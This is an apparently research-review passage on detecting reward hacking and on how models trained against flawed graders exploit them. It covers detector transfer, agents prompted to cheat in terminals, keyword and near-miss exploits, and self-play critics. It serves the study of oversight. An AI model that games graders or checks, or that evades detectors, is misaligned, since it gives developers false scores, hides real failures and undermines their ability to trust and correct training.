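Quan and colleagues tested transfer by leaving out datasets instead of categories. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to answer YES or NO to whether a response was reward hacking. In each of six rounds, they trained it on five datasets and tested it on the sixth. The scores are AUROC, and those after training are averages over three runs.

| Dataset left out | Before training | After training |
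|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Jozdien | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| Matonski | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| MALT | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| TRACE | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 0.869 | 0.729 |

One of these rounds seems to have accidentally tested the detector on a type of error absent from its training. In Countdown-Code, an agent has to solve an arithmetic puzzle but can get the reward by modifying the code that checks its answer. The dataset contributes 334 examples, and the reward-tampering category also has 334, so they are almost certainly the same ones. If so, removing the dataset removed the whole category, and the detector still improved. The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model scored 0.969 before any training and could still learn from examples of modified tests in the evaluation-gaming category.

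The result for School of Reward Hacks is the reverse. Its examples belong to output style gaming and evaluation gaming, and the Jozdien dataset kept both categories in training, but the detector's score still fell sharply, from 0.869 to 0.729.

A shortage of data may have contributed, since School of Reward Hacks is the largest dataset and removing it left the fewest training examples. But Jozdien is the second largest, and removing it produced the biggest improvement. Whether a category appeared in training poorly predicted whether the detector could recognise it in a new dataset. The datasets also differ in length, format and how their makers produced the cheating, and any of these could matter more than the category. School of Reward Hacks, for example, consists of short tasks whose prompts state a metric that a model can exploit.

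Training also made the detector's mistakes more confident. On the left-out datasets, average AUROC improved from 0.859 to 0.895, meaning the detector got better at ranking responses. But average negative log-likelihood, which heavily penalises confident errors, rose from 0.550 to 1.373, meaning its probability estimates got worse. A developer who treated its output as the probability that a response was a hack would sometimes be badly misled.

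The team tried to fix the School of Reward Hacks result with reinforcement learning. The model now reasoned before giving a probability p, and its reward was

1 − (p − y)²

where y is 1 for a hack and 0 for a clean response. With this reward, AUROC on School of Reward Hacks rose by about 0.018 instead of falling. Quan and colleagues say the gain isn't statistically significant. It does suggest that the earlier drop was not an unavoidable result of leaving out that dataset.

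Changing the format hurt performance even more. A detector trained on multiple-choice questions had an AUROC of 0.999 on new multiple-choice questions but 0.492 on open-ended responses, where the untrained model scored 0.783. Training on open-ended responses similarly reduced the multiple-choice score from 0.587 to 0.445. The two formats contain different mixtures of categories, so this isn't purely a test of format. Still, each detector did worse on the other format than it had before training, so training had removed or hidden some ability it already had.

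### Detecting the cheating or the talk about it

If a detector relies on a feature that happens to accompany familiar cheating, it will miss new cheating that lacks that feature. Belenky, Itria and Johns measured this kind of dependence in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (June 2026). They trained a tiny model, with about 14 million parameters, on runs from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of agents' attempts at tasks in a computer terminal. Each run includes the agent's reasoning, its commands and the terminal's output. The model turns a run into 128 numbers, and a simple classifier uses them to predict whether the agent cheated. No task appeared in both training and testing.

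The table also includes published results for large language models acting as judges, which read a slightly different selection of runs.

| Detector | AUROC | Cheating caught at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small detector, with reasoning | 0.947 | 83% |
| Same detector, reasoning removed for the test | 0.621 | 9% |
| Small detector trained without reasoning | 0.763 | 23% |
| Language-model judges, with reasoning | 0.947 | 62% |
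| Language-model judges, reasoning removed | 0.917 | 44% |

The small detector became nearly useless without the agent's reasoning. Retraining it on commands and output recovered some of the loss, so these contain evidence of cheating. The language-model judges made much better use of the same kind of evidence. The small detector was therefore probably too limited, or had too little data, to recognise cheating that was visible in the agents' actions.

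In a sample of 500 runs, 167 involved cheating. The detector with reasoning caught 143 of these, and the one trained without reasoning caught 74, including seven that the first missed. The detector trained without reasoning was more responsive to cheating when the agent inspected the files used to verify its work. The cases it missed mostly contained ordinary commands for listing and searching files, which look the same in honest work.

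The training data contains another possible shortcut, because the agents that cheated had been prompted to cheat. Belenky and colleagues excluded the version of these runs that included the instruction. When the instruction was included, a classifier that only counted words in the first two actions reached an AUROC of about 0.97, so a detector could do well by finding the instruction without learning anything about cheating.

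They used a version in which a language model had deleted the instruction and rewritten the agents' messages to remove references to it. They then dropped 1,246 of the 3,632 runs because the agent still mentioned its assignment, for example by calling itself an authorised red-team agent. All 2,386 remaining examples of cheating came from agents that had been told to cheat, so the instruction had influenced their behaviour even though it was no longer visible.

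About half of the examples labelled clean also came from agents with this instruction, which makes the shortcut less useful. A detector that recognised only whether an agent had received the instruction would have an AUROC of about 0.75. The detector with reasoning did much better than that. The one trained without reasoning scored 0.763, which is barely better, although at a 5% false-alarm rate it caught 23% of the cheating, compared with about 10% for the shortcut. The team had also trained both detectors' underlying models to represent whether the agent had received the instruction, which may have made the detectors more likely to rely on the shortcut.

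Some of the clean labels are doubtful too. The runs labeled clean include 1,212 in which an agent told to cheat earned no reward. Belenky and colleagues treat these as refusals, but Terminal-Wrench describes them only as attempts without a reward, so some agents may have tried to cheat and failed. A detector trained on these labels could learn to ignore unsuccessful cheating. Belenky and colleagues also don't divide the cheating by type, so their results can't show which new types the detector would miss.

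### Learning from unrelated examples

Research on image classifiers offers an older approach to unseen types. A classifier trained to recognise ten kinds of object will assign one of those ten labels to any image, often with high confidence. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained a classifier to give low-confidence answers on a large collection of unrelated images. They then tested whether its confidence was also low on unusual images from collections it had never seen.

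The training minimises the sum of two penalties:

average over ordinary images of [ −ln p(correct class) ] + λ × average over outliers of [ −(1/k) × Σ ln p(class) ]

k is the number of classes, the sum runs over all of them, and λ sets how much the outliers count (0.5 for images and 1 for text). The first penalty is the usual one for a classifier. The second is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, which with ten classes makes the penalty 2.30. If the classifier instead gives an outlier a 91% probability of belonging to one class and 1% for each of the others, the penalty is 4.15. In use, the classifier flags an input when its highest class probability is low.

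Outlier exposure worked well on unseen outliers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the original classifier raised false alarms on 34.9% of ordinary images when set to catch 95% of outliers. Outlier exposure reduced this to 9.5%. On a collection of newsgroup posts, with the threshold set to catch 90% of outliers, it reduced false alarms from 42.4% to 4.9%.

The choice of training outliers made a large difference. Adding random noise to ordinary images didn't help, because the classifier learned to recognise only the noise. Real, varied images worked better than images from a generator trained to produce difficult outliers. On CIFAR-10, the false-alarm rate was 11.8% after exposure to real images and 37.3% with the generator alone.

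The training outliers didn't have to resemble the ones in the test. A classifier of house numbers got better at rejecting emojis after training with photographs of natural scenes as outliers. For text, it helped to make the outliers look more like the ordinary examples, because the classifier could otherwise learn a superficial difference in formatting. Concentrating on the hardest outliers helped with the most difficult test cases but made the classifier slightly worse at rejecting simple ones such as noise.

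A critic faces a harder problem, because a wrong answer usually looks much like a right one. For example, a proof may be sound except for one misapplied theorem. Liznerski and colleagues found that training a detector on random photographs did little to help it find similarly subtle anomalies, such as defects in manufactured screws. They note that some of the best detectors for manufacturing defects train on artificial defects instead, which resembles training a critic on errors planted in good answers.

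They also tested a way of relying less on the particular outliers in training. An ordinary classifier draws a boundary between normal examples and known outliers, and a new kind of outlier can fall on the normal side. Their alternative places normal examples close to a central point and treats distance from it as the sign of an anomaly. If d is the distance, the penalty is

- d² for a normal example
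- −ln(1 − e^(−d²)) for an outlier

An outlier at a distance of 0.1 has a penalty of about 4.6, while one at a distance of 2 has a penalty of only 0.02. This method outperformed ordinary classifiers when there were fewer than 32 outliers or the outliers weren't very informative. But the detectors tested needed more outliers when the normal examples came from many classes. Good answers to open-ended questions are far more varied than photographs of a few kinds of object, so a critic might need very many examples for this approach to work.

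### Variety or volume?

Hendrycks and colleagues also varied the number of outlier classes. They exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to classes from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes. The area under the precision–recall curve was 78.5% with ten outlier classes, 85.1% with thirty and 85.3% with fifty. Adding more than fifty barely helped.

They attribute the improvement to diversity, but they don't say whether they kept the total number of outlier images fixed. Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so if they used all of them, ten classes supplied 5,000 outliers and thirty supplied 15,000. The improvement could have come from more classes, more images or both.

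Two of their other results are better evidence that variety helps. Using all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images as outliers hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier, while the same number of images from a very diverse web collection worked nearly as well as the much larger samples in the main experiments. But CIFAR-10 contains objects similar to those in CIFAR-100, such as trucks, so this similarity, rather than a lack of variety, may explain why it helped so little.

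None of the experiments with reward-hacking detectors separates variety from volume. Quan and colleagues' training sets ranged from 2,354 to 3,911 examples, depending on which dataset they left out. Sun and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed when they compared code reviewers, but the data organised by rule also contained cleaner and fuller comments than the random sample.

The results of Adversarial Reward Auditing suggest one reason why variety might help. The Auditor trained on flattery was much better at detecting overlong answers than the one trained on code gaming. Training on more types increases the chance that one of them is similar to whatever comes next. Suppose each type has an independent 20% chance of being similar enough. The chance that at least one is similar is

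1 − 0.8ⁿ

for n types, which gives 36% for two types, 83% for eight and 97% for sixteen. The real probabilities are unknown and types are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation shows how the benefit could be large at first and then level off, as it did with the outlier classes. It also means that a study with only two or three training types could find a large benefit or none, depending on which types the researchers happened to choose.

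A proper test would vary the number of error types and the number of examples separately. For example, with 12,000 faulty answers, a team could train one critic on two error types with 6,000 examples each, another on four with 3,000 each, and a third on twelve with 1,000 each. It would test all three on error types absent from all their training sets, at the same false-alarm rate, and repeat the experiment with different selections of training types. It would then train critics on all twelve types with totals of only 6,000 and 3,000 examples. If recall on the new types rose with the number of training types but hardly fell when the total was reduced, the team should spend its money on finding new kinds of failure instead of more examples of the ones it already has.

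## What happens when a model is trained against the grader?

Training a model on a grader's verdicts makes whatever the grader accepts more frequent, including wrong answers. An error type that was rare when the developer built the grader can therefore become the model's main kind of mistake. A benchmark's set of errors is fixed, so the errors a grader misses there don't become more common.

### How a rare error becomes common

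Suppose 20% of a model's answers to hard problems are correct, 79% contain familiar errors and 1% contain an error type absent from the grader's training. The grader accepts 90% of the correct answers, 5% of those with familiar errors and all of those with the unfamiliar one. After each round of training, the share of each kind of answer is

new share = old share × acceptance rate / average acceptance rate

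These invented figures lead to the following results.

| Rounds of training | Correct | Familiar errors | Unfamiliar error | Accepted by the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 79.0% | 1.0% | 23% |
| 3 | 93.5% | 0.1% | 6.4% | 91% |
| 10 | 87.5% | 0% | 12.5% | 91% |
| 30 | 45.9% | 0% | 54.1% | 95% |
| 50 | 9.3% | 0% | 90.7% | 99% |

The model improves for the first three rounds of training, then gets worse while the grader's scores keep rising. A developer who watched only those scores would think the model was still improving.

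The grader never changes. It catches 94% of the wrong answers at the start but only about 1% after three rounds, because training has removed nearly all the errors it can catch.

The later growth depends on the grader rejecting a tenth of the correct answers. If it accepted all of them, the unfamiliar error would have no advantage over correct answers and would level off just below 5%. Real reinforcement learning moves in smaller steps and often penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, so the change may be slower.

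*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of graders' mistakes and their effects on training. In one study, a verifier with no reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from the weakest generator but only 17% from the strongest. That study compared models of different ability and didn't train any of them against the verifier. It is evidence that better models make errors that are harder to catch, which would add to the effect of selection.

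### Random and systematic mistakes

Mistakes that a grader makes at random do less damage. Suppose it accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of correct ones, whatever the answers look like. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the gap between them is

1 − a − b

If a grader rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 20% of incorrect ones, the gap in average reward between correct and incorrect answers shrinks from 1 to 0.6. Correct answers still earn more on average, so the model learns in the right direction, but more slowly. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the grader's verdicts reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with no reversals. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a lower rate of reversals, 30%.

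Real graders' errors usually follow a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a grader's error systematic if it depends on features of the problem and the answer. A model can learn to produce or avoid those features, so the rate of systematic errors can change during training, while the rate of random errors stays the same.

The team trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program could check the answers exactly, so they could build faults into the grader and still track the model's true accuracy. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a sound grader. At each step, the model made four attempts at each of 64 sums, and training favoured those that scored above that sum's average.

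| Fault in the grader | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Makes moderate numbers of random mistakes | Rose more slowly, to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rose more slowly, to a similar level |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Levelled off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain polite word | Levelled off too low |
| Accepts any answer naming a certain programming language | Collapsed |

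By about step 50, the grader that accepted near misses was giving almost every attempt full marks. Because nearly all attempts then scored the same, training could no longer favour the better ones, and the model stopped improving. Accuracy didn't collapse, because getting close to the right answer doesn't conflict with getting it exactly right.

The two keywords had different effects because each led to different behavior. Models rewarded for the polite word put it at the start and then mostly did the sum correctly, while those rewarded for naming the programming language began writing code they couldn't run and making up its output. In one case, the model gave −33.054 for a sum that equals 79.637. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 64.3% with the polite word and 0.6% with the programming language, compared with 85.6% with a sound grader.

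To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many short phrases. Before training, they measured how common each phrase was and whether answers containing it were better or worse than other attempts at the same math problem. Common phrases led to collapse if they went with worse answers and tended to produce a plateau if they went with better ones. Rare phrases that went with worse answers became rarer and did no harm.

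A grader's error rate before training could be misleading. The team changed the grader that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those above the right answer, or only those below it. It accepted fewer wrong answers, but training against it produced worse results, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that it pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

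Rejecting correct answers did much less harm, even when the grader rejected everything written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector. Both then got better at arithmetic.

The team also tried replacing the faulty grader with an exact one on some training steps. When they used the exact grader on one step in ten, runs that had plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required it on every second step, and even then the model usually kept the rewarded habit alongside correct working. This remedy is easy to apply to arithmetic, but developers generally use critics for work that has no exact check. Real critics may also have several interacting weaknesses, which this experiment didn't cover.

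### What an average accuracy can hide

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, looked for patterns of error in four programs that compare a mathematical answer with a reference answer. These are rule-based checkers, not trained critics, but they often supply rewards in training. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewriting to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from the programs. Some rewrites preserved the answer's meaning and others changed it, so the kind of rewrite determined the correct verdict and nobody had to label the results by hand.

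On answers from published collections, two of the checkers accepted almost the same share of correct rewrites, 87.8% and 88.3%, but they had different faults that these percentages don't show. The first always gave a verdict but rejected some correct answers, often because of spaces or punctuation, so it needs better handling of formatting. The second accepted every correct answer it could read but returned no verdict on the rest, so it needs a better parser.

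The second checker also accepted 16% of answers that were off by one. Because it allowed a fixed percentage error, it accepted all of these when the right answer was 10,000 or more and none when it was smaller. A test using only small numbers would miss this fault, but a model trained on problems with large answers could get full marks for near misses. Xin ran no training, so the audit doesn't show whether a model would learn to exploit the fault.

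### Predicting which weakness a model will exploit

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin tried to predict exploitation before training begins. Their graders were language models that judge an answer against a reference. They studied 14 known patterns of response that contain no real mathematical work but that some judges accept as correct. For each pattern they calculated

exposure = answers per training step × frequency of the pattern × judge's acceptance rate

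In an invented example with 256 answers per step, one pattern appears in 2% of answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. Its exposure, the expected number of undeserved rewards per step, is about 3.1. Another pattern appears in only 0.5% of answers, but the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so its exposure is about 1.2. The prediction is that the model will exploit the first pattern first, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

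The model in training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had produced such patterns only 19 times in 174,760 answers. The researchers therefore planted them at different rates in a short earlier stage of training. Three of the 36 main runs were controls without planted patterns, and the model did not exploit the judge in any of them. The other 33 runs were divided among seven judges, and the model exploited the judge in 12 of those runs.

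The table compares exposure with simpler predictors. Each AUROC score measures how well a predictor separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones in the 24 runs with the four main judges.

| Predictor | Runs where it named the first exploited pattern | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Frequency of the pattern alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
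| Judge's ordinary accuracy | Cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

Higher ordinary accuracy did not make a judge harder to exploit. Two closely related judges were 97.9% and 93.3% accurate on the model's own answers. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one.

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the starting model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. When few attempts at a problem pass, an undeserved reward is further above the average, so training more strongly reinforces the attempt that received it. Lyu and colleagues calculate that such a reward counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones.

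They also recorded predictions for ten further runs before starting them. Exposure predicted the right pattern in three of the four runs where a rule blocked one pattern, and in all six where they had planted only two patterns. But it predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, the model later switched from the first pattern to one that the judge accepted more often. Similarly, in the invented example, the unfamiliar error slowly overtakes correct answers because the grader accepts it more often.

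The prediction is impressive, but the setting is narrow. The evidence comes from one small model and planted patterns, and the 12 exploited runs started from only three versions of that model. An answer with no working is also a much cruder failure than a subtle mistake in a proof. Most importantly, a developer can calculate exposure only for patterns someone has already listed.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known bias, such as a preference for certain words or for self-praise, and trained Qwen3-4B against that judge on open-ended tasks. The model exploited the bias in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 training steps. Exploitation began sooner when the favoured feature tended to appear in good answers early in training. The researchers suspect that the feature was too rare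 for the model to discover in the other two settings.

Exploiting the judge could leave the model worse than it was before training. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with an unbiased judge, and 36.1 after training with a judge that favoured self-praise.

### Renewing the failure data

As an exploited error spreads, it becomes easier to find. In the invented example, a reviewer who read 1,000 answers at the start would find about ten with the unfamiliar error among 800 wrong ones. After ten rounds, about 125 answers would contain it and almost nothing else would be wrong. Developers can take advantage of this by repeating four steps:

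1. Train the model against the current grader.
2. Collect new answers, including ones the grader accepts.
3. Label the errors by some means other than the grader's usual verdict.
4. Retrain the grader on old and new errors.

OpenAI used a version of this idea when it checked planted bugs against a current critic, and Adversarial Reward Auditing uses another in its alternating training. The third step is the hardest, because the grader can't reliably label errors it accepts.

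### Critics that play against a model hiding mistakes

Self-play reduces the labelling problem by having one model insert mistakes and another find them. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One, the "sneaky generator", changes a correct step of a mathematical solution into a wrong one, and the other, the critic, judges whether steps are correct. Both models first learn from examples based on PRM800K's human labels.

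A change to a step counts as an error only if it prevents a correct solution. To test this, another model tries several times to finish the problem from each version of the step. It must succeed at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered version. If the critic misses the error, the generator gets a reward of 1 and the critic gets −1. If the critic catches it, the rewards are reversed. The strict condition makes the labels more reliable, but it excludes mistakes that a solver sometimes recovers from.

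The generator and critic also need to be well matched. After one round, the new generator beat the new critic in only 13.2% of games, and adding data from those games to the training set lowered the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench from 76.8% to 72.0%. The same generator won 32.5% of games against the original critic, and training on those games instead raised accuracy to 77.7%.

Chen and colleagues tested the final critic on errors from outside the loop, using equal numbers of correct and wrong steps from three human-labelled collections.

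| Test | Before self-play | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, average | 70.8% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| PRM800K, average | 71.0% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| DeltaBench, average | 54.9% | 58.8% | 60.5% |
| DeltaBench, wrong steps caught | 64.0% | 49.3% | 52.8% |
| DeltaBench, correct steps accepted | 45.9% | 68.4% | 68.2% |

The PRM800K result is less independent because the initial training data also came from that collection. On DeltaBench, which contains longer reasoning than the critic had trained on, the average improved only because the critic raised fewer false alarms. It caught fewer real errors than it had before self-play.

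*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to find claims that a supplied document doesn't support. A generator writes such claims, and the detector examines each one ten times. The generator's reward is 1 − d, where d is the fraction of attempts in which the detector catches the claim, or zero if the detector never catches it. A claim caught in two of the ten attempts earns 0.8. This reward is meant to produce claims that are hard for the detector to catch but not impossible.

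The generator learned an easier way to fool the detector by writing true claims. As a result, correct answers entered the training data labeled "hallucinated". The team then rewarded a claim only if it omitted the known answer to the question or named something found in neither the question nor the document. After that, the generator began producing refusals and meaningless replies, so the team penalized those.

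These checks also limit the kinds of error the detector is trained on. A response that gives the right answer but invents a causal link between two people named in the document would fail both tests, so the generator is not rewarded for writing one.

Yang and colleagues trained the first detector on human-labelled data from RAGTruth and tested later versions on the same benchmark. They also report that the benefits carried over to LLM-AggreFact, the fact-checking test, which played no part in the loop. This tests the detector on outside errors, but doesn't show how well it would catch errors from another model trained to evade it.

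### DeepSeekMath-V2 and harder proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, renewed their training data with a model's genuine attempts instead of deliberate mistakes. The team, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, first had experts score proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatal flaws. A verifier learned to write an analysis and give a score, with a reward based on

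1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

A verifier could get this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw. The team therefore trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. Including its assessment in the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of scoring accuracy. However, the meta-verifier also measured that quality, so the increase is weak evidence by itself.

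The verifier's scores then served as the reward for training a proof generator. As the generator improved, it wrote proofs with errors that the verifier found harder to catch, and the team used these to retrain the verifier. People labelled the new proofs at first, with the verifier's analyses to help them. In the last two iterations, an automatic procedure replaced them:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
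2. The meta-verifier checks each reported problem several times and decides by majority vote.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score. If no reported problem holds up, the proof counts as correct. The procedure sets aside unclear cases.

Repetition helps with errors that the verifier catches only occasionally. If each analysis has an independent 5% chance of catching an error, at least one of 64 analyses will catch it about 96% of the time. But if the verifier can't recognise a type of error at all, more analyses won't help, and the procedure would label proofs with that error as correct and train the next verifier to accept them. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks, which makes it less likely that this happened on a large scale.

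The team tested the finished system on contest problems from outside the training loop. Using up to 64 analyses of each proof, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, according to expert graders. Its proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 analyses. These results are good evidence that the verifier can guide a strong generator, but they don't measure how often it accepts flawed proofs by other models. The team measured the verifier's accuracy on a held-out part of its training collection.

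*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test, using 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral mathematics in which experts marked the errors. The team did not test DeepSeekMath-V2, but they did test DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a later model from the same company. It accepted 78.1% of the valid proofs and rejected 70.6% of the invalid ones, but gave adequate reasons for rejecting only 55.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. These proofs are harder to judge than usual, because the team chose ones on which another verifier had given inconsistent verdicts.

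Even this benchmark contains no proofs by a model trained to get past the grader being tested. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that comes closer, in which researchers retrained a judge on patterns that had fooled it. When they used the retrained judge in reinforcement learning, the average number of wrongly accepted answers fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses happened again. They then searched for new weaknesses and found patterns that the retrained judges still accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.
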